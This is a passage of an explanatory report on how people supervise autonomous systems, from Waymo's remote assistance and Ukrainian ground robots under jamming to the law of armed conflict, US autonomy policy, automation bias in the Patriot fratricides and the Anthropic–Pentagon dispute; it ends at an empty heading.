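Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so cars there need to ask less often. Like a play in the OFFSET trials, this lets a single decision cover every car in the area. It is a sensible fix for power cuts, but the next surge in requests may have a different cause. In Wuhan, a mass outage stopped at least 100 self-driving cars in traffic, according to Semafor's *Safety fears could slow China’s robotaxi rollout* (2026).

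San Francisco has asked the California Public Utilities Commission to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. Hiring agents in proportion to the fleet would not be enough. If Waymo doubled to 6,000 cars and 140 agents, it would still need about 21 minutes to answer a request from every car, and twice as many cars would be stopped in the road during that time.

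## Why are battlefield robots still driven and watched by people?

A robotaxi agent can serve dozens of cars because each car drives itself and only sometimes sends the agent a question, but a Ukrainian ground robot can take up a pilot's full attention for a whole night. Ukraine is the best place to find out why, because its forces use uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) every day against an enemy who is trying to destroy them.

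*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian UGVs carried out more than 100,000 missions between the start of 2026 and 20 August, or about one every three and a half minutes. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that the Defence Ministry's monthly count rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. These figures don't show how many missions succeeded.

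Ground robots are used mostly for transport. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of their heaviest users, about 95% of tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2% are combat. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* attributes more than 9,000 missions in one month to armed robots. That number fits the ministry's total for March (9,072), which covers missions of every kind, so armed robots probably carried out far fewer.

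The pilots work at a distance because the job is dangerous. CEPA, a US think tank, describes a drone strike that killed the driver of an armoured vehicle on its way to a wounded soldier. Later attempts to rescue that soldier left six more people injured. The danger doesn't explain why the robot still needs a pilot, though.

### One mission, from planning to return

On 5 March 2026, Ukrainian forces made public the evacuation near Pokrovsk of a soldier who had stepped on a mine and lost a foot. His comrades gave him first aid and moved him to a dugout. The commander of the 25th Brigade, call sign Burzhui, told Levytska (2026), in *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated*, that mines, enemy fire and a long, difficult route ruled out an ordinary vehicle, which left going on foot or sending a robot. The brigade sent a Bizon, a UGV with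 a capsule for the casualty, on a trip of about 12 kilometres each way.

Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire* follows a similar 12-hour mission in Vovchansk and describes in more detail how crews divide the work. Mechanics spend hours working on the tracks, bearings, cameras and radios. A pickup truck takes the robot to a launch point, where the crew checks the connection before driving back to safety. A pilot at a control point then takes over. The robot follows a route the crew programmed in advance, while the pilot steers it around potholes, craters and debris. The mission therefore combines supervisory control with teleoperation, with mostly teleoperation on bad ground.

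The pilot sees the ground through a low camera on the robot, and a reconnaissance drone can show the same area from above, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). The pilot may connect to the robot through a Starlink satellite terminal, a direct radio signal, a fibre-optic cable or a relay carried by a drone. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* explains that crews choose according to range, terrain and jamming. In the Pokrovsk evacuation, the crew could also talk to the wounded soldier through an intercom in the capsule, according to ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026).

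About halfway along the return route, the crew was told to hide the robot because many Russian drones were overhead. Nets along the road made it hard to turn into the forest, so the crew stopped it at the roadside. A Russian FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small attack drone whose pilot steers using its video feed, then hit the robot. ArmyInform says the robot was moving at the time, but the unit's commander says it had stopped.

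The crew lost all contact. After 10 or 15 minutes, Burzhui reported that they had probably lost the robot and needed to launch a drone to find out what had happened. About five minutes later the soldier phoned. He had jumped out and reached a position held by the neighbouring 68th Brigade, whose drivers took him the rest of the way. The operation lasted about 12 hours. In a shorter version, Bidochko says only that the robot was hit and "briefly lost communications", but omits that the casualty finished the journey without the robot.

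The robot's own awareness made little difference here, because people already knew about the drones and decided where to stop. After the strike, the crew knew less than their passenger did, because almost everything they knew about the robot came over a link that had failed.

### What a robot can't work out for itself

To follow a pre-set route, a robot has to determine its position and detect whether the route is still passable. Near the front, it often can't do either. "When GPS signal is lost, we move blind," one of the Vovchansk pilots told Ukrinform. His crew then navigates by map, with help from reconnaissance. On one mission, visibility fell below a metre, and everyone huddled over phones and tablets to recognise individual bushes and turnings. On another, a fallen tree blocked the road. A planned route of 10 kilometres can easily become 20, so the pilot also has to judge whether the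 battery will last.

Craters cause the same trouble as the ditches in DARPA's off-road tests, and a pilot watching video may not see them well either. Jorge Rivero, a former US bomb-disposal technician, writes in his article for the Modern War Institute that in Afghanistan in 2013 he spent nearly 40 minutes moving a robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. The robot had four cameras, but none gave a clear view of what its tracks were about to hit. Every few metres he stopped, switched between cameras and tried to build a three-dimensional picture from four grainy images.

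Better sensors, such as the lidars on DARPA's vehicles, would improve a robot's awareness, but they may not be worth buying. An army that expects to lose a robot after a few trips has good reason to leave out expensive sensors and have a person interpret cheap video. Some of the gap in awareness would therefore remain even if engineers solved the technical problem, because armies would choose to save the money.

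Neither the robot nor its pilot can see a buried mine, so supervision helps only if someone else knows which ground is mined and tells the pilot. Mud is partly visible, but its depth is hard to judge from a picture. Mud, FPV drones and the danger of mines stretched one evacuation of two soldiers to seven hours, according to Ukrinform's *National Guard shows ground robot evacuating wounded soldiers in Pokrovsk sector*.

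Recognising other machines is difficult too. Serhii, the pilot in Vovchansk, once came across a shape he couldn't identify and took it for a drone. It turned out to be another ground robot, probably from a neighbouring unit. A classifier might have made the same mistake, but Serhii knew he was unsure and could ask colleagues.

Much of what matters also lies beyond the range of the robot's sensors. The Pokrovsk crew knew drones were nearby because someone told them. A self-driving robot would need the same warnings in a form its software could use, and it would have to weigh them against the mission. It might have to decide whether to hide for an hour with a casualty who is losing blood.

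The enemy also keeps changing the conditions. According to the Modern War Institute, workshops inside Ukrainian brigades change radio frequencies and software as new Russian jamming appears. Driving software trained on last month's front may meet new obstacles, and an enemy who knows what the software looks for can try to fool it. Ukraine also has about 550 robot models from 270 manufacturers, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*. Many AI models that control robot arms fail when a single camera is moved, so software that works on one of these vehicles may not work on another.

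Combat adds tasks that the machines can't do. An officer in NC13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's strike-robot unit, told Reuters (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*) that ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or trench as infantry can. Headlines about robots that fight "on their own" usually mean that no soldiers went with them. In 24 Kanal's *Коли роботи з ШІ зможуть самі нищити окупантів*, Lieutenant Andrii Kopych of the Khartiia unit describes such an attack on a building in Kupiansk. His team planned it for several days, and the operators drove the robots from more than 40 kilometres away. He says they were also lucky with the weather.

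Robots can already do part of the watching when they stay in one place. The Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, reportedly held off Russian troops for 45 days. According to BGR, its software can either flag any movement in view or look specifically for enemy soldiers, whom it can detect at more than 2,000 feet. An operator with a tablet still controls the vehicle, so the software handles some of the perception but the operator does most of the comprehension. Holding a position also avoids the problems of driving, although *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that the battery needed recharging every two days.

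### What destroys the robots

A robot-unit commander from Khartiia says robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, and blames FPV drones and mines (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*). If these figures are averages and every mission carries the same risk, the chance of losing a robot on each mission has risen from 7 or 8% to between 25 and 33%.

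The loss rate at Kupiansk is probably higher than on most of the front. At that rate, Ukraine would have lost about 6,300 to 8,400 ground robots in the 25,143 missions in August. It ordered 25,000 in the first half of the year, or about 4,200 a month, so it could not have replaced such losses for long.

Some routes are even more dangerous. Russian forces trapped one Ukrainian soldier for 33 days, and six robots were destroyed on the way to him before a seventh brought him back. If each robot had a one-in-three chance of being destroyed, six losses in a row would happen only about once in 700 attempts. Bidochko considers losing six robots to save him justified, since the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly over the same ground.

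Russian drones destroy most of the UGVs that Ukraine loses, according to the Modern War Institute. The table sorts some known incidents by whether better situational awareness of its own would have helped the robot. The judgements in the last column are inferences from the published accounts.

| Incident | What happened | Would a more aware robot have escaped? |
|---|---|---|
| Pokrovsk, reported March 2026 | An FPV drone hit a robot that had stopped on a road | Probably not, because the crew knew about the drones but found no cover |
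| First Medical Battalion, reported December 2025 | An FPV drone hit a robot carrying a casualty, on the second attempt | Probably not, because the robot had already detected a drone |
| Vovchansk, around the start of 2026 | A drone apparently followed two lost soldiers to the robot and dropped munitions on it | Perhaps, if the robot or its crew had noticed the drone in time |
| Mines near Kupiansk, 2026 | Mines shortened the robots' working lives | Only with sensors that can find mines |
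| Assault near Lyman, late October 2026 | Russian drones attacked 28 armed robots | Probably not, if the Russian account is right |

Knowing about a threat is of limited use to a vehicle that can neither hide from it nor outrun it. In the first two incidents, the crews knew about the drones, but both robots were still hit. The Pokrovsk crew stopped when it learned of the drones. In the other incident, described in Ukrainska Pravda's *First Medical Battalion releases footage showing how armoured capsule saved defender* (2025), the robot detected a drone and the crew decided to keep moving as fast as possible.

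The assault near Lyman was much larger. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps apparently sent 28 robots, 18 with pairs of grenade launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. Footage spread in early November. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) concludes that the Russian drones won but that the next 28 robots might get through. The Ukrainian version, *Роботи замість піхоти*, adds that the Russians seem to have spotted the robots from a distance, and that the video doesn't show whether any got close enough to attack. Axe calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind. Defence24 is more cautious because the number of robots and the outcome both rest on Russian sources, and Kyiv had not confirmed the action by 6 November.

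If the Russian account is right, the robots were lost to enemy fire. A Russian drone commander told the state news agency RIA Novosti that ground robots are slow, cannot dodge and can usually be destroyed by a single drone, according to Soha's *Lính Nga nói rõ điểm yếu của robot mặt đất Ukraine*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Kopych agrees that an FPV drone can easily hit anything that moves on the battlefield. The planners' awareness may have mattered more than the robots'. During Operation Vivaldi, an earlier offensive in the same sector, the corps used electronic warfare to limit Russian drones while its forces advanced. It isn't clear whether the corps did so this time.

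Failures of awareness are probably more common than these incidents suggest. A robot that drives into a crater and gets stuck becomes an easy target, and if a drone then destroys it, the crew will probably report a drone strike. The 25th Brigade recovered a damaged robot that had failed to reach its destination near Pokrovsk (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated*). Terrain, a lost link or enemy fire could have stopped it.

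### When jamming removes the operator

At the front, the link to the operator often fails when the robot needs it. Russian forces jam the signals, and Ukraine's own equipment also interferes with them. According to the Modern War Institute, Starlink terminals often deliver as little as 10 megabits per second, which results in poor video. Hills and vegetation obstruct radio signals to ground robots more than to aerial drones, according to 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*.

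The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* calls connectivity the biggest single constraint on UGV operations and warns against depending on one satellite provider. Russian forces, for example, had to look for other communication systems after they lost access to Starlink, according to Ukrinform.

Rivero's team in Afghanistan regularly lost contact with its robot, usually when a building or a ditch blocked the signal. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. In Ukraine, a drone might kill anyone who went into the open after a robot that had lost contact, so forces have a strong reason to let the robot continue by itself.

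Jamming cuts a battlefield robot off from its driver whether or not the robot can manage alone. A robotaxi company, by contrast, is supposed to remove the driver only after the car has shown that it can.

The earlier comparison shows why driving on alone can still be sensible when jamming prevents a robot from asking for help. Suppose the robot has a 20% chance of being destroyed if an operator drives it, 50% if it drives itself and 80% if it stops in the open. The operator should drive whenever the link works. If the link is lost, the robot should drive itself because that is the safest option left, even though it understands its surroundings no better than before.

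More autonomy on the battlefield is therefore weak evidence that robots have become more aware, since it may only be a response to worse jamming.

The cargo also affects the decision. If a robot carrying water takes a wrong turn, the army loses some water and a fairly cheap machine. If the same robot carries a wounded soldier on the way back, it might do better to stop near friendly troops, where the soldier can get help. If the robot carries a weapon, a mistake could kill the wrong people, so the decision involves law as well as cost.

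### Cables, relays and automatic homing

Ukrainian forces deal with lost links in several ways, most of which keep the operator in control. One is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the robot and carries video and commands through glass, so radio jamming doesn't affect it. But the cable catches on trees and rough ground and breaks, according to 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga*, a Vietnamese summary of Axe's article.

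A relay receives the signal and sends it on, which helps when a hill or a wood stands between the operator and the robot. Ukraine's Defence Ministry lists a relay as part of a typical UGV system, along with the vehicle, a control station and communications equipment, according to Focus' *Без единого пехотинца*. Ukraine is also trying to fit several kinds of link to each robot, so that one can take over when another fails.

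GPS jamming needs a separate remedy because a robot with a perfect video link may still be unable to determine its position. According to the military analyst Ryan (2026), the 3rd Army Corps set up ground radio beacons during Operation Vivaldi to keep its aerial drones flying through heavy GPS jamming.

*Automatic homing*, also called terminal guidance, takes over some of the driving or flying. The operator finds a target in the video and marks it. Software on the drone or robot then follows that part of the image and steers towards it, so the machine can finish its approach if the link drops. Low-flying drones often lose their signal in the last stretch, when the ground blocks it or they come close to a jammer.

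| Remedy | Problem it addresses | How it can fail | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Radio jamming | The cable snags or breaks | Drives throughout |
| Relay | Hills, trees and distance | The enemy jams or destroys the relay | Drives throughout |
| Several links on one robot | Failure of a single link | Damage or jamming affects all of them | Drives throughout |
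| Radio beacons | GPS jamming | The enemy finds or jams the beacons | Drives or flies, with a better idea of the position |
| Automatic homing | Loss of the link near the target | The software loses the target or follows the wrong object | Chooses the target, but may be unable to correct a mistake |

There are no reliable public success rates for automatic homing on ground robots. The closest figures for ground robots in general come from their lifespans near Kupiansk, which imply that 67 to 75% of missions there end with the robot still usable. These figures don't measure whether the robot delivered its cargo.

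A success rate for homing would also mean little unless it were compared with the rate for the same crews working without homing under the same jamming. If jamming cuts the link in the last stretch of six in ten attempts, and every attempt with a working link succeeds, then four in ten succeed without homing. If the software can finish the approach in 80% of the cases where the link fails, the total rises to 8.8 in ten. The success rate more than doubles, even though the software only has to keep following a target that a person has already chosen. On a day without jamming, homing would add nothing, because every attempt would already succeed.

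This is a much smaller task than driving 12 kilometres through mud and craters with a casualty on board, because it is brief and needs no judgement about where to hide or when to turn back. The 24 Kanal article about the Lyman assault makes a larger claim, that heavy drones carry ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, where the robots start moving towards their targets autonomously. Defence24 also reports that the corps has flown robots into the Russian rear, but it describes operators using the armed robots, so the claim about autonomous driving is best treated as unverified.

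### How competition pushes towards less supervision

Russia has similar machines and problems. According to Focus, Russian troops used tracked robots with grenade launchers near Avdiivka in March 2024 and later introduced the Courier and Impulse, but there is no confirmed case of Russia attacking with dozens of combat robots at once. An episode near Pokrovsk in autumn 2025 resembled the Lyman assault with the sides reversed. Russian forces drove a Courier by remote control onto flat ground, where a Ukrainian drone crew on patrol spotted it and FPV drones destroyed it, according to 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025).

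The United States and China have less recent combat experience with such robots. The US Army cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle, which cost about $3 million, and is starting again, while China has used $3,000 robot dogs in urban warfare exercises, according to the trade site Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE*. Exercises show little about how a robot performs when an enemy jams it. Rivero wants US forces to link ground robots with overhead drones, which would provide some of the awareness a low camera lacks without requiring much more of the robot.

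The usual argument for automation is that there are too few soldiers. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13's robots, told Kottasová and colleagues that Ukraine would never have more personnel than Russia and had to gain its advantage through technology. His corps wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline infantry this year.

But remote control already achieves most of that saving. If each of August's missions had kept one pilot busy for 12 hours, about 400 pilots would have been driving at any moment. Axe puts Ukraine's shortage of trained infantry in the tens of thousands. Software that replaced every pilot would free relatively few people, and the robots would still need mechanics, loaders and pickup drivers. Individual units feel the shortage more sharply. The battalion in Vovchansk uses the same people to repair and drive its robots, and some of them stay on their feet for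 nearly two days. They would probably welcome a robot that could drive itself along the easy parts of a route.

Assaults strengthen the case for automation because they can take many people to run. If each of the 28 robots near Lyman had its own operator, the attack needed 28 operators, plus drone crews to watch from above. Controlling robots in groups, as in DARPA's swarm trials, would require fewer operators, but each robot would have to do more by itself.

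Jamming also puts pressure on armies to let robots act without an operator. If one side's robots stop when they lose contact and the other side's keep going, better jamming helps the second side more. The first side then has a reason to let its robots continue too, even if it would prefer to keep a person in control and neither side believes its robots are ready. Fibre-optic cables and better relays weaken this pressure because they let an army keep its operators in control without giving up the mission.

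Falling prices have a similar effect, because a cheaper robot can make more mistakes before supervision pays for itself, at least if it carries only supplies. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, told Reuters that the West had largely missed the drone revolution and should prepare for the next one, in which ground robots replace infantry. Ryan also wants Western armies to learn from Ukraine's robots, but through formal analysis that adapts the lessons to other forces and places. Without that analysis, an army might copy a robot built to keep moving under Russian jamming and use it without supervision where the links work and an operator could have prevented its mistakes.

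## Must a person decide when a robot uses force?

Jamming gives an army a reason to let its robots continue without an operator, and an armed robot that does so may choose whom to attack. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons systems as those that "select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input". By this definition, a robot that searches a wood and fires at anything its software labels an enemy soldier is fully autonomous, but a drone that homes in on a tank its pilot has marked is not, because a person selected the tank.

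### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people, not machines. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It does not require a person to approve each shot, but anyone who uses a weapon must be able to meet three duties with it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these duties as customary law that binds every state.

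*Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the harm excessive.

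| Duty | What the attacker has to work out | Awareness needed | How a robot might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is this a lawful target? | Perception and comprehension | It takes a farmer with a long tool for a rifleman |
| Proportionality | How much civilian harm is likely, and is it excessive? | Projection, plus a judgement of value | It counts the people in view but not a family in the cellar |
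| Precautions | Is the target what it seems, and is that still true? | All three levels, until the weapon strikes | It does not notice a civilian car that arrives after it has chosen its target |

Judging whether an attack is proportionate requires weighing values as well as knowing the facts. Even if an attacker knew for certain that destroying a bridge would kill four civilians and delay an enemy column by six hours, the attacker would still have to judge whether the delay justified the deaths.

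The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A robot can follow that rule only if it can tell when it should be uncertain. This is the same calibration problem, but here an error could kill someone.

### A soldier who can no longer fight

Suppose an armed robot's camera shows a man in enemy uniform lying beside a rifle, and its detector labels him a combatant with 97% confidence. The label is correct, but the man may be taking aim, hiding, asleep or bleeding to death. The law forbids an attack on him if he is bleeding to death and allows it in the other cases.

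Under the protocol, nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly hurt to defend himself. He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape, so a wounded man who keeps shooting may still be attacked. The rule protects anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so an army cannot escape it by sending a robot that is unable to recognise such people.

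An accurate detector can therefore be a poor guide to whom the robot may shoot. Suppose it labels 1,000 people as combatants and is right about 990 of them, or 99%, but 50 of those 990 are wounded or surrendering. A robot that fired at everyone it labelled would make 60 unlawful attacks, only ten of them because of classification errors. Having the robot ask for help when its confidence is low would not prevent the other 50, because it would be correctly confident that those people were combatants.

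Surrender may be easier to detect than a wound, since a soldier who surrenders wants the enemy to notice. Engineers could train software to look for raised hands, a white cloth or a dropped weapon. A soldier with a broken arm might manage none of these, and he cannot know which gestures the software recognises. Some soldiers also fake surrender in order to kill. The law forbids this, but an army still may not ignore genuine surrenders on the grounds that some might be false.

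A soldier who is a lawful target when an operator marks him may throw down his rifle ten seconds later. If jamming has cut the link by then, the operator can't call off the attack. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or so, while a ground robot might drive towards its target for much longer.

An operator with grainy video from a low camera might not recognise a dying man any better than the software does, but she can ask a drone crew for a view from above, watch for movement or wait. A soldier facing the same man at 20 metres might die if he waited. The operator risks only a machine, so the law can reasonably require more patience from her.

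### What is an "appropriate" level of human judgment?

The best-known national policy on the subject is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, whose current text dates from January 2023. It requires designers to make sure that the people who command or operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. It bans no type of weapon and does not require a person to approve each attack. According to the department's summary, a weapon must also have proved reliable under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war.

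The policy does not cover unarmed machines, mines, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance over a wire. It therefore excludes supply robots, and probably also attack drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the policy also does not apply to the CIA, the police or border forces.

The Arms Control Association notes that the department did not define the key word, "appropriate", in either the original directive of 2012 or the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the US government defended the flexible wording on the grounds that no fixed level of judgment suits every context. That is true, since intercepting a missile over the sea and shooting a person in a street call for different levels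 of judgment. But under this wording, an outsider has almost no way to show that a commander exercised too little judgment.

The phrase's flexibility also matters in diplomacy. CNAS (2023), a US think tank, called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and said changing it would have been very significant. According to DoD ManTech, a defence official described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change". The revision clarified, among other things, which weapons need an extra review by senior officials before development and again before use.

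A larger change may be coming. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could signal a major shift in policy on autonomous warfare. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a new public text. The directive doesn't seem to have been revised in 2025 either, because NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the 2023 wording was still the policy in June 2026.

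That article, a Bloomberg report, also describes new US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the usual terms for supervision, the person would move from *in* the loop to *on* it. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", though it also warns against relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true even if the doctrine is right about future systems, because the official was describing current practice.

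It is harder to know what happens inside individual projects. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment, as Pentagon guidelines encourage. Monitoring matters because human judgment over a weapon depends on someone noticing when it starts to behave differently. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, however. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had at least begun to apply the guidelines.

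### When approval is not much of a decision

Requiring a person to approve an attack helps only if that person might refuse. Two accidents with the US Army's Patriot air defence system during the invasion of Iraq show that a person's formal approval can add little.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British military inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight fitted the broad criteria for one. The battery sent an electronic identification request but got no reply, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace because much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the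 United States.

The crew were formally in the loop, but nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system whose classification they had to check. The army had trained them to react quickly and to trust that system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer misunderstood what the machine would do and thought there was still a decision to make.

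People can make the same kind of mistake without a classifier. Between those two accidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating method had been largely automatic. It also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so few real missiles, even a very accurate system's warnings will often be false. A system that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would give about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so a crew that trusted every warning would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

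Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to mention, while those without it missed about 3%. Many also followed the aid's advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

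Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to targeting, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In some cases, participants had advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the result only suggests how training might affect an air defence crew.

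An operator who must approve every attack may still prevent few mistakes. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are mistakes. If the operator approves 90% of the mistaken recommendations and 98% of the correct ones, she prevents five mistaken attacks, lets 45 go ahead and wrongly blocks 19 correct ones. An army could measure how well its operators catch mistakes by slipping known errors into exercises and counting how many they reject. The share of recommendations with a human signature doesn't measure this, because it would be 100% however many errors the operators caught.

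### The case against approving every attack

The strongest practical objection to human approval is that it can be too slow. A missile that appears 30 kilometres away and flies at 900 metres per second arrives in about 33 seconds. A crew member who needs ten seconds for each decision could deal with three such missiles, but not with ten arriving together. People can instead decide in advance that a system may fire by itself at objects of a certain size and speed, in a certain area, for a certain time. The US directive exempts some human-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from its extra senior review.

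The Pentagon is also increasingly inclined to treat delay as a danger. Under a September memo on counter-drone systems, commanders must weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of such weapons. It concerns how quickly units get equipment and does not change the rules for using it, but a shorter review leaves less time to find out what a system misclassifies.

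Advance permission works well for missiles because few other objects fly like them, though the Patriot accidents show that some do. It works badly for people, who may be in the same place and moving at the same speed for many different reasons. Jamming is a weaker argument than speed for letting a robot attack people without a person's decision, since a robot that loses its link can usually hold its fire. It may lose the fight, but nobody would die because of a machine's mistake.

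Human soldiers are also a low standard in some respects. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has argued that a robot could behave better than they do, because it has no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. A 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq found that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. This is evidence against leaving decisions to exhausted people under fire, but weaker evidence against leaving them to a remote operator, who is out of danger, although she may be just as tired.

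### Would perfect awareness be enough?

Those who want a person to decide usually appeal to context, accountability and dignity. If a robot could perceive, understand and predict everything relevant at least as well as any person, the argument from context would no longer apply, but the arguments from accountability and dignity still could.

The argument from context rests on the claim that a person can understand why a man is running or what a funeral looks like, while a machine cannot. The argument would not apply to a robot that understood these things too.

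Accountability is less clear. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine. This problem arises mainly when the weapon does something that nobody intended or could have foreseen. A commander who sends out a robot knowing exactly what it will do is responsible for the result, much as if he had fired a rifle. Better, more predictable machines would therefore reduce the problem, but eliminating it would also require the law to name the person responsible.

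The objection that killing by machine violates human dignity would remain however good a robot's sensors became. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a decision to kill should come from someone capable of weighing a human life, and that a machine treats the victim as an object to process.

People already kill without any thought for the individual, which weakens the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a grid reference knows nothing about the soldiers there. If being killed by a machine is an indignity, it is unclear why being killed by a shell is not. A defender of the argument can reply that someone did at least decide that the people there should die, but a commander who releases a robot into a trench has decided much the same. Given the choice, most people who might be killed would probably prefer a machine if it mistakenly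 killed half as many civilians as human soldiers did. The dignity argument is most convincing when a robot selects particular people by their appearance or behaviour, and it does not apply to shooting down missiles.

This gives two different reasons for keeping a person in charge. One gets weaker as robots become more aware, and the other does not.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, is largely about reliability. Anthropic supplies AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations in Iran, as NDTV reports. The company insists that the technology is not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force. The word "yet" implies that the reliability objection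 is about present awareness, so better models could overcome it. The insistence on human decisions might rest on the same doubts or on principle.

The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop describes how the department uses AI and doesn't address how reliable the AI is. On paper, the Pentagon and Anthropic share a standard, because the directive requires weapons to be shown to be reliable before use, but they disagree about who enforces it. Anthropic wants to limit how customers may use its product, while the June memorandum, according to Crowell & Moring, orders the termination of contracts with companies that wish to limit government use.

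Both sides have a reasonable case. A government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. But the developer may know more than any customer about how its model fails, and the Pentagon's own checks look weak. Its responsible AI division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February, according to KJZZ.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported at the start of October that an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting. Later that month, Anthropic was asking the full court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. On 30 September, the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command that will provide robotic systems across the US military, according to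 The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

### What states agreed in Geneva

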